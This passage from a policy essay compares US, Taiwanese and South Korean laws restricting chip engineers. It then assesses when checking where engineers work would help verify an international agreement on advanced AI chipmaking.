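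Toolmakers withdrew American staff from some Chinese fabs within days of the rule. But the rule regulates what people do rather than where they are, and it doesn't require anyone to register. In October 2023 the department exempted people who work for companies based in the United States or in many friendly countries, because those companies face controls of their own. A person can also escape the rule by giving up American citizenship and residence. AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, was an American citizen in 2022, but the company's 2024 annual report lists him as Chinese.

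American export law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which may require a license. A chip company may therefore need government permission before a foreign engineer can work on some of its processes. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could use this system to restrict AI research.

Taiwan changed two laws in 2022. One of them, its law on relations with mainland China, now requires people who work on "national core key technologies" to get permission to travel there if the government has commissioned or funded their work above a set level. The requirement continues for three years after they leave the job, and violators can be fined NT$2 million to NT$10 million (roughly $60,000 to $300,000). The government's first list of these technologies, from December 2023, included chipmaking at 14 nanometers and below. Because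 of the funding condition, though, an engineer on a purely private project may not need permission.

The other law, the National Security Act, makes it a crime to pass trade secrets in these technologies to China or another foreign power, with a prison sentence of five to twelve years. It does little to stop an engineer from taking a job abroad if they bring only good judgment and no trade secrets.

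South Korea has gone furthest toward a register. Under a law on strategic industries that took effect in August 2022, companies can, with government approval, designate specialists in certain technologies, including advanced chips. They can sign contracts with these specialists that restrict moves to foreign competitors and require them to report where they work after leaving. If a company fears a leak, it can ask the industry ministry for the specialist's entry and exit records. A separate law sets a minimum prison term of three years for taking the most sensitive technologies abroad, and since July 2025 the maximum fine has been 6.5 billion won (more than $4 million).

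The Korean system includes much of what personnel verification would need, such as a list of names and records of new jobs and travel. However, it serves Korean companies and the Korean government, and foreign inspectors have no access to it. It could help catch engineers who leave for a secret fab in another country, but it would not expose one that the Korean government had built itself, since that government would control the records.

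### When would it be worth doing?

| Assumption | Value of checking where engineers work | Most important people |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI needs the newest chips, and inspectors can account for every EUV machine | Low | People who could build a new EUV machine |
| Older machines are easy to hide, but the process is still difficult | High | Engineers with recent experience of that process |
| Much older processes are good enough | Low, because too many people know them | Nobody in particular |
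| Licensed fabs keep making AI chips | Moderate for finding a secret fab, and none for finding false production figures | Yield engineers and other possible whistleblowers |
| All advanced chipmaking stops | High for the first few years | Former teams that are still together |

Only the second and last assumptions make chip engineers a clearly stronger case than nuclear weapons scientists. The last, a worldwide halt to advanced chipmaking, seems very unlikely because phones, cars and medical equipment depend on the same fabs. The second is more realistic, since SMIC has already shown what experienced engineers can do with older machines. It also depends on inspectors starting their list early, because a government planning a secret fab could choose its engineers before the agreement began and never report them.
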